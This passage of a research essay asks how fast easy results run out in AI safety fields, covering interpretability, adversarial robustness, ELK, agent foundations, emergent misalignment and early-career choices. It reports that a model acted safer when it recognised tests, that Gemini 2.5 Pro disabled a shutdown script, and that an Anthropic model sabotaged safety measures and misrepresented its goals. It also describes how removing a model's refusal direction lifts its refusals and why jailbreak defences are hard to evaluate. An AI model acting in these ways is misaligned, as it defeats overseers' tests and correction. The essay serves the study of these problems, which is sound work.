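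SAE work went from a breakthrough to a fad in about two years, and a good beginner's project in early 2024 could look dated within a year or two. Nanda's guide exempted some SAE work from this criticism, including substantially different methods and the use of SAEs to investigate strange behaviour.

### The turn to practical work

Nanda had entered the field hoping to understand neural networks almost completely. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he described a "deep seated conviction that models are comprehensible". One of his own early results encouraged this. He had studied a network trained on modular addition, which is adding numbers on a clock face, and found that it used trigonometry. If a number is an angle on the clock, the network can combine two of them with identities such as:

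cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Nobody had programmed the network to use this method, and Nanda found it by studying the network's internal numbers. If researchers could explain one small network this well, they might be able to do the same for a large one.

By September 2025 he thought completely reverse-engineering a large model was "basically doomed". He had come to believe that models have some structure people can understand, along with a very long tail of minor rules and biases. His team gave other reasons for pessimism. SAEs leave a substantial error that shows no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part did. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so there is much more to explain.

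Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an "incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". In December 2025 his team announced that it would choose problems for their importance to safety, try simple methods first, and judge its progress on tasks with measurable results.

Their main example came from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of harmful behaviour had fallen to zero, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team made a steering vector from prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations. The model then misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. That figure depends on the vector, because several others stopped the model from mentioning tests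 without making it misbehave. But the team had used arithmetic a beginner could follow to expose a problem with a real safety test.

A beginner couldn't have done it, however, because only Anthropic's staff could study the model's internals before its release. Nanda's team attribute part of Lindsey's success to being among the first to look inside new models and having access to private training data, which left "a lot of low-hanging fruit to stumble upon". Such access doesn't require unusual skill, but a student can't get it through two weeks of hard work. Some of the easiest useful results in interpretability may now be available only to people inside AI companies.

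Outsiders still have some options. Nanda's team think it is much easier to make a big difference by studying reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, than by studying SAEs. Two researchers the team mentored, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to check its work. The base model could also check its work, but was bad at telling when to do so. When Venhoff and Arcuschin let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back, they recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage.

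The simplest method may be to read what the model writes. Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. Someone with no training in interpretability could have discovered this if they had thought to check.

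### The case for understanding

Some researchers think the practical turn gives up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay by Yogesh, argues that the field needs separate scoreboards for understanding a model and for improving its behaviour, because a method can do one without the other. If researchers use both at once, Yogesh expects them to favour the one with clear numbers, until "the metric moved" becomes the only result anyone recognises. Interpretability researchers would also compete at a disadvantage, because studying a model's internals takes extra work that their rivals can skip.

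Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic announced in May 2026. Anthropic trained Claude to translate its own activations, which are lists of numbers, into ordinary English. The result is ambitious and could make a model's internal state readable to people who have never trained an SAE. But Anthropic acknowledged that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation, and that the translator might describe things that aren't there. Yogesh concludes that the method may fail both as a way to understand models and as a safety tool, because it doesn't reveal a mechanism and a safety team can't fully trust its explanations.

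A safety team can still use a fallible explanation as a lead and test it in other ways, so that conclusion goes too far. Nanda's team also count some tests of understanding as practical tasks. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model deceives people can predict which small change to a prompt will stop it, and someone else can check the prediction. The two measures of progress overlap wherever understanding leads to a prediction like this.

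Yogesh has a stronger argument about discoveries whose value nobody can foresee. Lindsey's team spent a month or two exploring a vague question about the helpful character that a chatbot adopts. They found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this character, which led to a testable idea for making the model harder to manipulate. Nanda's team concede that the project might have failed if it had started with a measurable task. They call ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and don't want it to stop.

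Someone could also support ambitious work before it produces useful results. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue between researchers, one participant compared this to industrial policy, in which a government subsidises an industry that can't yet compete. Sceptics can use the comparison too, since subsidised industries sometimes never become competitive. A newcomer therefore has reason to ask how long the work has been supported on this basis and whether it is catching up with simpler methods.

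### Did the early critics get it right?

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published a series of detailed criticisms of interpretability research in February 2023. He argued that people should judge interpretability tools by whether they help engineers do something. He also thought that researchers relied too heavily on toy networks and hand-picked examples, and that AI safety researchers often gave new names to ideas others had already developed.

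Casper also released two small networks and challenged readers to work out the rule behind each one's training labels and the mechanism the network used. This removed a common source of bias, since the people solving the problems hadn't chosen them. In May 2023, StefanHex announced a hackathon team's solutions in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (2023). The team had worked out how the second network assigned its labels. So the methods worked on problems set by a critic, but the networks were small, and Casper's doubts about larger ones remained.

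Casper's main objection has held up well. Nanda's team changed its plans when it finally compared SAEs with simpler tools on practical tasks, as Casper had urged people to do. Casper and Nanda also co-authored the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, which states that researchers must solve many open problems before the field delivers many of its practical benefits.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie wrote another critique in August 2023. He doubted that interpretability would let anyone check a model for deception, and thought too many junior researchers were choosing it over other safety work. Nanda made a similar argument to the first in a 2025 article titled "Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI", but added that no other method would be reliable either, and that even a moderately reliable one would be very valuable. Segerie was therefore right to doubt the strongest promises made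 for interpretability. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 work has since weakened the broader case against the field, because people who knew how to work with a model's internals made a safety test more informative.

Critics also questioned the field's theories. *mech interp lacks good paradigms* praises Anthropic's 2021 framework for breaking a language model's calculations into separate parts, but judges two other frameworks not rigorous enough to build on. If that is right, newcomers who extended those two could have done careful work on weak foundations.

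### Which signs gave a warning?

Measures based on counting would not have helped much. Nanda and his interviewer at 80,000 Hours estimated that the field had grown from a handful of people to a couple of hundred in about five years. If a handful means five, then under logarithmic returns each new person in 2025 added about a fortieth as much as a newcomer at the start. That estimate would have been a reason to expect fewer easy wins, but it depends only on the field's size and would have been the same if SAEs had worked perfectly.

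Paper counts are even less informative. Shallow Review's catalogue *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 14 papers on how networks develop during training, 12 on tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, and only three on pragmatic interpretability. A newcomer who avoided topics with few papers would have missed pragmatic interpretability, which Google DeepMind's team had just called the most promising topic for new researchers. Looking for topics with few papers would not have singled it out either, because causal abstraction, which tries to match a network to a simpler description of what it computes, also has three.

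The field's central topics changed quickly. Nanda called his list out of date after about 19 months, and the fad for SAEs lasted about two years. But Chu and Evans found that small fields normally have high turnover, so a student couldn't have used it to judge whether interpretability was healthy. They could have used it to estimate how soon a project might look dated. Disruption scores would have come too late to help.

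Independent discoveries pointed to new easy wins rather than saturation. The two teams that published SAEs in autumn 2023 had drawn on the same older idea at nearly the same time. Several groups also worked on a problem from Nanda's list, superposition in attention heads, which are the parts of a language model that move information between words. Olah and colleagues mention their own earlier work and that of two other groups, and Thaman's team also studied the problem. In July 2023, Anthropic published a correction to its first example because its researchers had wrongly thought that the network needed many attention heads for a task that two could do.

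Rediscoveries were an earlier but limited warning sign. SAEs derive from sparse coding, and Nanda says linear probes are much older than mechanistic interpretability. Researchers extracted steering vectors from a language model in 2022, and other groups presented closely related methods in 2023 under names such as "activation addition" and "representation engineering". After Casper's complaint in February 2023, readers could have started checking whether apparently new results had older names.

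The field's name, "mechanistic interpretability", may have made this harder. *Mechanistic?* (2024), a paper on how the term's meaning has changed, quotes Chris Olah, who founded OpenAI's interpretability team. A senior colleague had dismissed all interpretability because of one unconvincing method, and Olah wanted a name that would make such sceptics look again. The term originally meant working out the algorithms in a network's internal numbers, but Olah says it later came to cover many other things. A new name can attract people to a neglected problem, but people who search only for the new term can miss older work.

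Old ideas can still be valuable in a new setting, so researchers could learn whether SAEs would be useful by comparing them with simpler methods, but not from the fact that the idea was a rediscovery. Probes and steering vectors already existed when the first SAE papers on language models appeared, so researchers could have run the comparison within a few months. Nanda's team turned to such tests after the first half of 2024. By then many newcomers had started SAE projects, partly because the most experienced researchers were working on SAEs too.

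A student in early 2024 could have noticed, without any forecasting skill, that SAE papers rarely compared their results with a probe. The student could then have run that comparison as a first project, which would have taken little work and been informative whichever method won.

### How the claim scores

In his 2025 guide, Nanda wrote that people new to the field when he began mentoring them often published a paper at a top conference within a few months. They weren't typical beginners, because they had won places in a selective programme and worked full-time under an experienced researcher. Their results could also be important. One of them, Andy Arditi, led a project showing that a single direction in a model's activations largely determines whether it refuses a request. Removing that direction makes the model answer requests it would normally refuse.

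Language models have probably made publishing even easier. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his latest group of researchers was notably more productive than earlier ones, and he suspected that language models were the main reason. If so, because they can speed up coding without helping researchers ask better questions, easy papers could become more common even as easy discoveries run out.

Many results needed correction. In one celebrated study, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked for directions to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, which suggested the edit had changed a fact the model reasoned with. Later work found that the edit may have overridden the old fact instead of replacing it. If someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model could answer "Rome". Nanda still considers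 the original study valuable, because the model did draw consequences from the edit. But using the same approach to delete dangerous knowledge might only hide it.

Experience didn't prevent such mistakes. Nanda says he started one of his papers on small networks with a hypothesis and found what looked like good evidence for it, but follow-up work showed he had got some things wrong. He told The Inside View that his early research style was partly to keep trying to confirm his guesses, and he now tells newcomers that their results are probably false until they have tried hard to disprove them. A beginner in 2022 could get an interesting result in two weeks, but ruling out other explanations could take much longer. Nanda's time estimates may have been about right for getting a result but too short to include checking it.

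The claim is weakest if a win has to be useful. Very little of the posted work on the list's first 98 problems bears directly on preventing harm. The field's most practical tools are probes and steering vectors, which are simple and partly borrowed. In one experiment, a probe detected harmful requests about 99.9 percent of the time, even when users disguised them to get past the model's defences. Nanda warned 80,000 Hours that this sounds more impressive than it is, because nobody had yet tried to fool the probe itself. Even so, probes need little enough computation to run every time someone uses a model, and a student can learn to build one quickly.

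Working on toy problems might still have prepared newcomers for useful work later. Nanda's team think that the skills people learned by reverse-engineering small networks now help them investigate suspicious behaviour in large ones. Someone who worked out in 2023 how a toy network sorts a list may have learned to test competing explanations, even if nobody needed the answer. No one has compared these people's later work with that of researchers who started on practical problems, so it isn't clear whether the toy problems were good training or delayed more useful work.

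## How did similar claims fare in other areas of AI safety?

Interpretability is only one branch of AI safety, and its mixed record may not be typical. To compare it with another branch, we need a claim with a known date about how much progress researchers could expect, and enough time since then to check it. Four research agendas roughly qualify. Somebody published a pessimistic judgment about adversarial robustness, and somebody did the same for agent foundations. An organisation showed some optimism about eliciting latent knowledge by offering prizes. Emergent misalignment fits less well, because hardly anyone had an opinion about it until the first results appeared in February 2025.

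These four cases aren't a random sample, because people remember claims that turned out strikingly right or wrong and forget agendas that faded without comment. The cases can show that a supposed sign of easy wins sometimes fails, but not how often. A fairer test would start from an old list of agendas. Shallow Review's *Methodology* describes a yearly catalogue of technical AI safety agendas, now in its third edition, which keeps a "graveyard" of inactive ones. Someone could take every agenda in the first edition, look up what its supporters expected, and check whether it happened.

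### Adversarial robustness

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to fool a machine learning model, and adversarial robustness is the ability to resist such attacks. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini uses the example of a cat that a model mistakes for guacamole. Nobody would gain from that error, but it shows how easily an attacker can make a model fail.

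For images, researchers can state the problem exactly. An attacker looks for a small change δ to an image x that makes the model f as wrong as possible about the correct label y:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel i

L measures the model's error, and the limit of 8/255 means each pixel can change by at most about 3 percent of the full brightness range. The attacker calculates which way to nudge each pixel to increase the error, nudges them all, and repeats. With a perfect defence, no change within the limit would fool the model.

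Researchers have put a lot of effort into adversarial examples. Carlini's (2018) reading list for newcomers, last updated in November 2019, linked to a collection of more than 1,000 papers on the subject. The collection had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. If returns to effort were logarithmic and papers were a fair measure of effort, one more paper in 2025 would have added about a fourteenth as much as one in 2019.

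*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research group FAR.AI, rates adversarial robustness low on neglectedness and low to medium on tractability, because a great deal of work had brought "only modest progress". This judgment has held up well. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) also found little measurable progress over the previous decade. Researchers kept proposing improvised defences that seemed to work, but later tests showed that most were flawed.

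In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them disrupted the calculation attackers use to decide how to change each pixel, which stops the standard attack without making the model much more robust. The researchers designed new attacks that broke six of those seven completely and one partly. They had taken every defence of a certain type instead of picking weak ones, so the exercise was close to an equal-effort trial. The results suggested that a defence was fairly easy to publish but very hard to get right. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide that Carlini wrote with colleagues, warned that an attacker could often reduce a model with superhuman accuracy to random guessing.

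Many researchers have since moved from images to language models. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and two colleagues, including Carlini, argue that this move made progress even harder to measure (2025). They originally called the paper "Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate", but published it at a major conference in 2026 under the blunter title "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress".

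Defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, are hard to evaluate. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge. If a defence includes a filter that resembles the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score while missing everything the judge misses. Attackers can't change a word by 3 percent as they can a pixel, so automated searches work poorly and people still find the strongest attacks by hand. Companies also update their models without saying so, which can make a result impossible to repeat. Rando and colleagues list seven obstacles of this kind. Jailbreak research faces six of them, and research on data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data, faces all seven.

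Schwinn and colleagues put more of the blame on the goals that researchers chose. If they are right, better goals might fix the trouble fairly soon. Both papers recommend simpler problems with clearer measures of success, but Rando and colleagues point out that the image problem was already simple and well defined, and it remains largely unsolved after a decade.

They also consider two objections to their view. Researchers may seem to be making less progress only because they have moved from a toy problem to the real one, and newer models are generally harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues reply that newer models resist average attacks better, but most models still produce harmful answers under the worst attacks. How much this weakness matters depends on the harm. A defence that stops 99 percent of attempts is very useful against insults, but much less useful against instructions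 for a weapon, where one success in a hundred could be a disaster.

Researchers who attack models have had plenty of easy wins. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, and handwritten prompts often do. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the text version of the Shallow Review catalogue, lists 57 outputs under red-teaming (attacking models to see what goes wrong) and 44 under the agenda that includes SAEs. Some of the red-teaming outputs concern other kinds of misbehaviour, but the number suggests that people could still find new failures without much trouble. Building a lasting defence that year would have been much harder for a newcomer.

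### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model may contain information that its answers don't reveal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, calls the problem of getting a model to report this information "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). ARC's main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief stole the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the video would look normal, but the system's internal numbers might record that the diamond was gone.

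An obvious solution is to train a second program, called a reporter, to read those numbers and answer questions about the vault. People would train it on cases where they know the right answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One, a translator, would report what the system's numbers record. The other, a simulator, would work out what a person watching the video would believe and report that. The two give different answers only when the person would be mistaken, and in those cases nobody can supply the correct answer.

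In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would solve this problem. The deadline of a few weeks implies that outsiders could contribute something in that time, though the center didn't publish a tractability rating. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* explained that the judges might answer a popular idea by posting a counterexample, a situation in which the idea would fail. Later entries had to deal with that counterexample and all the earlier ones, so the problem got harder as the contest went on.

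Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reported 30 proposals from 25 people, of whom 8 shared $70,000. Holden Karnofsky, better known as a grantmaker than as a machine learning researcher, would have won $15,000 if he hadn't been on ARC's board. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

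The contest had many wins if a prize counts as one, since about 16 percent of the proposals won a prize after at most a couple of months' work. But the prizes rewarded promising ideas, and none of those ideas became an accepted solution. The success rate may also depend more on the organisers than on the problem. An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, ran from 2017 to 2019 and accepted work on alignment in general. According to a page on the forum LessWrong, its four rounds drew 99 entries and had 17 winners, or about 17 percent. If the success rate depended mainly on how easy the subject was, two contests with such different subjects would be unlikely to have almost the same rate.

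The overlap between entries would have been more informative. One entrant sent ARC two rough ideas and learned that existing counterexamples probably covered both. If the judges had grouped all 197 proposals by central idea, they could have used the Good-Turing method to estimate how likely the next entry was to contain a new idea. The method would have suited the contest better than it suits a research field, because the entries arrived within weeks and the same judges read them all. But entrants could read the posted counterexamples and avoid the ideas they covered, so the estimate would have been somewhat too optimistic.

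Some entrants won no prize but learned useful skills. One wrote that the contest had led them mostly to ideas that didn't work, but had also taught them "a few basics of modern ML", which also counts as a success by the standard Nanda set for beginners in interpretability.

ARC later turned to more basic mathematics and published a paper on how to reason about quantities when nobody knows how they are related, which it considered central to its approach to ELK. By 2025 this line of work was called heuristic explanations, and its goal was to predict a network's behaviour from its internal structure at least as accurately as someone could by running the network many times. Shallow Review estimates that between 1 and 10 full-time researchers work on it.

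Another 20 to 40 people work on extracting latent knowledge from existing models. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues, for example, trained language models to keep a secret and then tested ways of getting it out. The researchers know the secret, so they can tell at once whether a method works. That makes this version of the problem much easier to study, but it removes the central difficulty of the vault, where the person asking doesn't know the truth. The original problem was still open at the end of 2025, when Arb Research noted that another agenda was distinctive in not requiring a solution to ELK.

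### Agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations use mathematics and philosophy to study idealised agents. For example, they ask how an agent could rewrite its own program and be sure of keeping its goals. For many years the main centre for this work was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded in 2000.

MIRI (2024) wrote in its end-of-year update that it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and started moving towards public communication and governance in 2023. One reason it gave, in January 2024, was that the alignment field was "very unlikely" to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave another reason, that an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development had come to seem relatively more hopeful. MIRI said it would keep supporting some technical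 work, but *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists MIRI's agent foundations group, with 10 full-time researchers, as having ended in 2024.

MIRI's claim is about time, and it gives little evidence about whether the field had easy wins. A group might make steady progress on a problem that needs 50 years of work and still be right to stop if it expects to have only ten. MIRI was also comparing research with another use of its staff. Its forecast is still hard to score, because nobody has solved alignment and the deadline hasn't passed yet. AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected, which supports MIRI's concern about time.

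Other researchers have carried on, including some who used to work at MIRI. Abram Demski studies "tiling agents", systems that could build successors with the same goals, and Sam Eisenstat has published a theory of how minds form concepts. John Wentworth, who criticised the rest of the field for choosing problems because they are easier to work on, looks for concepts that very different minds would all arrive at. Vanessa Kosoy leads a team of three building a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems.

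Arb Research summarises the argument for continuing as follows. A theory of agents in general should apply however future AI systems are built, whereas a tool made for today's neural networks may stop working if their design changes. Researchers might also prove that certain designs can never be safe, which would save others from trying them. Someone could accept MIRI's forecast and still find this convincing, because the stakes are so high that even a small chance of success may justify a few people devoting their careers to it. People mostly disagree about how small that chance is and what else those researchers could do.

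The field's small size is an ambiguous sign of whether easy wins remain, because one of the most experienced groups left after judging progress too slow, which is a much better reason for neglecting a problem than never having looked at it.

The usual signs of easy wins might have misled a student in 2015. The field was young and tiny, researchers rarely duplicated each other's work, and a capable mathematician could prove a new theorem about an idealised agent in a few months. A referee could confirm that the proof was correct, but finding out whether the theorem mattered could take decades, because that depended on whether the agent resembled a real AI system. AI systems that prove theorems may speed up the proofs, but they can't shorten the time it takes to learn whether the theorems matter.

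### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported training the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then began to give misaligned answers on subjects unrelated to code. It did so about 20 percent of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original model almost never did. *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, mentions praise for Nazis and a suggestion of murder as a solution to marital problems.

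The researchers called this emergent misalignment. As a control, they trained a model on conversations in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant wrote the same kind of code, but this model didn't become misaligned. So insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter.

Few people could have put emergent misalignment on a list of promising problems. Most experts the team surveyed before publication didn't expect the result. Soon afterwards, two members of the team, Betley and Daniel Tan, published *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, which served much the same purpose as Nanda's list for interpretability. They implied that other people could make progress on the subject, and this proved right almost immediately.

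One reason was that the experiments needed little computing power. Edward Turner and colleagues produced the effect in models with only half a billion parameters, small enough to train on a single graphics card. They called these "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study, because researchers deliberately give such models a fault in order to study it. The team trained them on bad medical advice and other harmful texts instead of insecure code, and got more coherent misaligned answers than the original experiment had.

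Others varied the experiment or looked for its cause. James Chua and colleagues found the effect in reasoning models, and Mia Taylor and colleagues produced it by training models to cheat on harmless tasks. At OpenAI, Miles Wang and colleagues used an SAE to find features that resembled a misaligned character and became more active after the harmful training. Arb Research describes the area as a new agenda that "quickly led to a stream of exciting work", and lists 17 outputs and 10 to 50 full-time researchers. At least two of the 17 are essays on other subjects, and the catalogue also counts Wang's paper under both character training and the study of how training changes a model. Even so, the area didn't exist in January and had more than a dozen results by November.

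Several teams have reproduced the basic emergent misalignment result with different models and data, but its interpretation is less certain. One critique, *Emergent Misalignment as Prompt Sensitivity*, attributes part of the effect to how strongly the models respond to the wording of a question.

The work has also been useful. ARI reports that an experimental Anthropic model learned to cheat in real programming exercises of the kind used to train the company's commercial models. It then tried to sabotage safety measures and misrepresented its own goals, although nobody had trained it to do either. This showed that the problem could arise by accident in ordinary training. Researchers responded with inoculation prompting. They tell a model during training that a mild form of misbehaviour is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to misbehave more generally. Shallow Review lists most of the industry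 as funding this work, less than a year after Betley's paper.

By 2026 some of the research questions had become harder. Narrow harmful training damages a model unevenly, so the model may give terrible answers to one test question and normal answers to another. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why. They varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. They could partly predict which questions the model would answer badly from its activations before the harmful training. The training also shifted the activations in similar ways for the training prompts and the test questions, which may help explain why the bad behavior spreads.

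Zhang and colleagues report some of this cautiously, calling one correlation a set of "potential signals". In spring 2025, a newcomer could show that a new kind of data produced the effect and expect people to be interested. A year later, this team needed many training runs and a statistical comparison to reach weaker conclusions. The original question took one experiment to answer, and the remaining questions are about when and why the effect occurs. A single paper can't establish that the easy wins have gone, but the forager model would predict this change.

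### Did youth, crowding or feedback matter most?

The 2025 catalogue gives rough estimates of how many researchers work in most of these areas. It has no single agenda for adversarial robustness, so the table uses the two closest agendas.

| Case | Agenda in the 2025 catalogue | Full-time researchers | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Safeguards that detect and block attacks | 100+ | 6 |
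| Adversarial robustness | Red-teaming | 100+ | 57 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Extracting latent knowledge | 20–40 | 9 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Heuristic explanations | 1–10 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | Agent foundations | No estimate | 10 |
| Agent foundations | Natural abstractions (Wentworth) | 1–10 | 10 |
| Agent foundations | Tiling agents (Demski) | 1–10 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | Learning-theoretic agenda (Kosoy) | 3 | 6 |
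| Emergent misalignment | Emergent misalignment | 10–50 | 17 |

These figures are only precise enough to distinguish large areas from small ones. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, and one person can count towards several agendas. The catalogue covers only public work from December 2024 to November 2025, and its compilers admit they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems". That favours areas like emergent misalignment, where results are easy to present in a paper.

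Outputs per researcher would be a poor measure of easy wins, because the catalogue counts a blog post and a year-long experiment equally, and people who build safeguards inside companies may publish very little of their work. By this measure, Kosoy's group would have two outputs per person, emergent misalignment between 0.3 and 1.7, and safeguards at most 0.06.

A comparison of the cases themselves is more useful. Attack and defence need separate rows because their records were so different.

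| Work | New at the time? | Crowded? | How soon could researchers tell if they had succeeded? | Easy wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on models | No | Yes | Often within minutes | Many |
| Defences against attacks | No | Yes | Quickly for known attacks, often years for new ones | Many papers, few lasting results |
| ELK proposals, 2022 | Yes | No | Within weeks, from the judges | Prizes, but no solution |
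| Agent foundations | At first | No | Quickly for a proof, perhaps decades for its relevance | Some theorems, few known uses |
| Emergent misalignment, 2025 | Yes | Not at first | Within days | Many |

A field's age was a poor guide to whether it still had easy wins. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and emergent misalignment were both new when outsiders began working on them, but the outsiders produced lasting results only on emergent misalignment. Attacks on models were an old subject by 2025, and people were still finding new attacks easily.

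Crowding was no better a guide to whether a field had easy wins left. Agent foundations never had many researchers, yet its central problems remained hard. Red-teaming had more than a hundred researchers and kept producing results, partly because companies kept releasing new models to attack. Crowding may still matter within a single topic, since the first researchers to study emergent misalignment probably ran the simplest experiments.

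Fast, trustworthy feedback is the sign of easy wins that best fits these cases. Someone who attacks a model or trains a small one on bad advice soon sees whether the attempt worked, and another team can repeat the test. Researchers who built defences also got quick scores, but these covered only the attacks they had thought of. Reconstruction error had a similar weakness in SAE research.

Unlike hindsight, this explanation is useful before a project starts, because a student can usually find out in advance how long a test takes. But it is partly true by definition, since nobody can finish quickly if it takes years to find out whether they have succeeded. The five rows also can't show how strong the relationship is, because they were chosen with the outcomes already known. Fast feedback mostly predicted whether newcomers could get results that were publishable and true, while the usefulness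 of those results depended on the question. A new jailbreak and the discovery of emergent misalignment could both take days to confirm, but the discovery led companies to change how they train their models, while another jailbreak often shows only that one more model has an expected weakness.

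## What should someone starting a research career do with this evidence?

Someone choosing a first research project usually wants to learn how to do research, build a record that others recognize, and produce results that matter. An easy win can help with the first two aims without producing a result that matters.

Advice about easy wins often leaves out whether the aim is to learn, to get a job or to advance the field. Repeating a published experiment is excellent practice but adds little to a research record. A small improvement to a fashionable method may help with a job application but contributes little to the field. A long attempt at an important problem may leave a student with nothing to show a hiring committee. Two students with different aims could therefore agree about how many easy wins a field has left and still be right to make different choices.

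### What it costs to come second

Students often worry that somebody will publish their idea first. Structural biologists overestimate how likely this is, and Hill and Stein found that they also overestimate how much harm it does.

| Question | Biologists' average guess | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is a rival to publish first, once a team has submitted its paper? | 27% | 3% |
| How likely is the losing team to publish anyway? | 67% | 85% |
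| How many fewer citations does the losing paper get? | 59% | 21% |

A 3 percent chance of losing 21 percent of a paper's citations is an expected loss of about 0.6 percent. The biologists' guesses imply an expected loss of 16 percent, about 25 times as much. Even with the 8 percent risk found in races for the most prestigious journals, the expected loss would be under 2 percent. A student who drops a good problem for fear of a rival is probably giving up more than the risk justifies.

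Newcomers suffer more than these averages suggest. After losing a race, scientists who had been publishing for seven years or less received 34 percent fewer citations to their later work, compared with 16 percent fewer for veterans. About 47 percent of the newcomers on winning teams published another biomedical paper within five years, compared with about 41 percent of those on losing teams. Reputation matters too. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65 percent of the citations to the two papers, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent.

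These teams had all finished their work. Teams that learned of a rival's paper earlier took 1.4 years longer to finish, partly because they added more structures or studied what the protein does. A student with three months of funding can't extend a project that long. But a protein has one correct structure, so a second paper adds less than it might in a field with more open-ended questions.

Racing also lowers quality. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025) reports that biologists in the most competitive races finished two months sooner and produced less accurate structures. Other scientists often improved these structures later. A newcomer who is too late to be first can sometimes do useful work by checking a rushed result.

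### Changing direction

A student whose topic goes stale can move to another, but the further researchers move from their previous work, the less impact their new work tends to have. Hill, Stein, Dashun Wang and colleagues reported this "pivot penalty" in a 2025 *Nature* paper that analyzed millions of papers and patents. They found it in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it had grown over five decades.

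The timing of a move may also matter. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, a study of physicists' publications, found that those who switched topics often early in their careers published less overall, while those who switched often later published more. Switching may not have caused the difference, because people whose first projects fail have more reason to switch. According to the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, Pauline Mattsson and Sotaro Shibayama concluded that exploring topics by trial and error early on builds creative skills that last more than ten years.

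These findings are easier to reconcile if we distinguish changing fields from dropping a project. The study of physicists could detect a switch only when someone had published on both topics, so a student who tries six small projects in a month and abandons five would not count as having switched. Someone with no publications also has little expertise to leave behind. It therefore makes sense for new researchers to explore widely before committing to a topic, then stay long enough to use what they have learned about it.

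### When to enter a new topic

Researchers who enter a growing topic tend to get more citations. *The association between topic growth and citation impact of research publications* (2021) found this in all eight disciplines it covered. This is partly because a growing topic has more new papers to cite the old ones.

Entering a field early also helps, at least on average. *Prediction of citation dynamics of individual papers* (2019) counts the citations that papers on several physics topics with clear starting dates received in their first three years. Papers published soon after a topic began received more citations on average, but many later ones received far more than the average. *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) compares pairs of papers, one led by a man and one by a woman, and attributes the gap in their citations to who published first.

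Early papers don't always have a citation advantage. *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (2008) found that a substantial number of later papers still received many citations. They would have received almost none if researchers cited papers purely in proportion to how often others had already cited them. In research on adult neural stem cells, early papers collected citations at about the same yearly rate as later papers and had more only because they had been around longer.

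New fields also seem to suit people who are starting out. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2021) divides the life of a field into five stages, from creation to late decay. Papers from the first stage had about two authors, compared with 4.5 in the last. First-stage authors were typically 8 percent of the way through their careers, compared with 60 percent for last-stage authors, and wrote about twice as many papers over a lifetime (55 against 27). A student may find it easier to lead a project that needs only two people.

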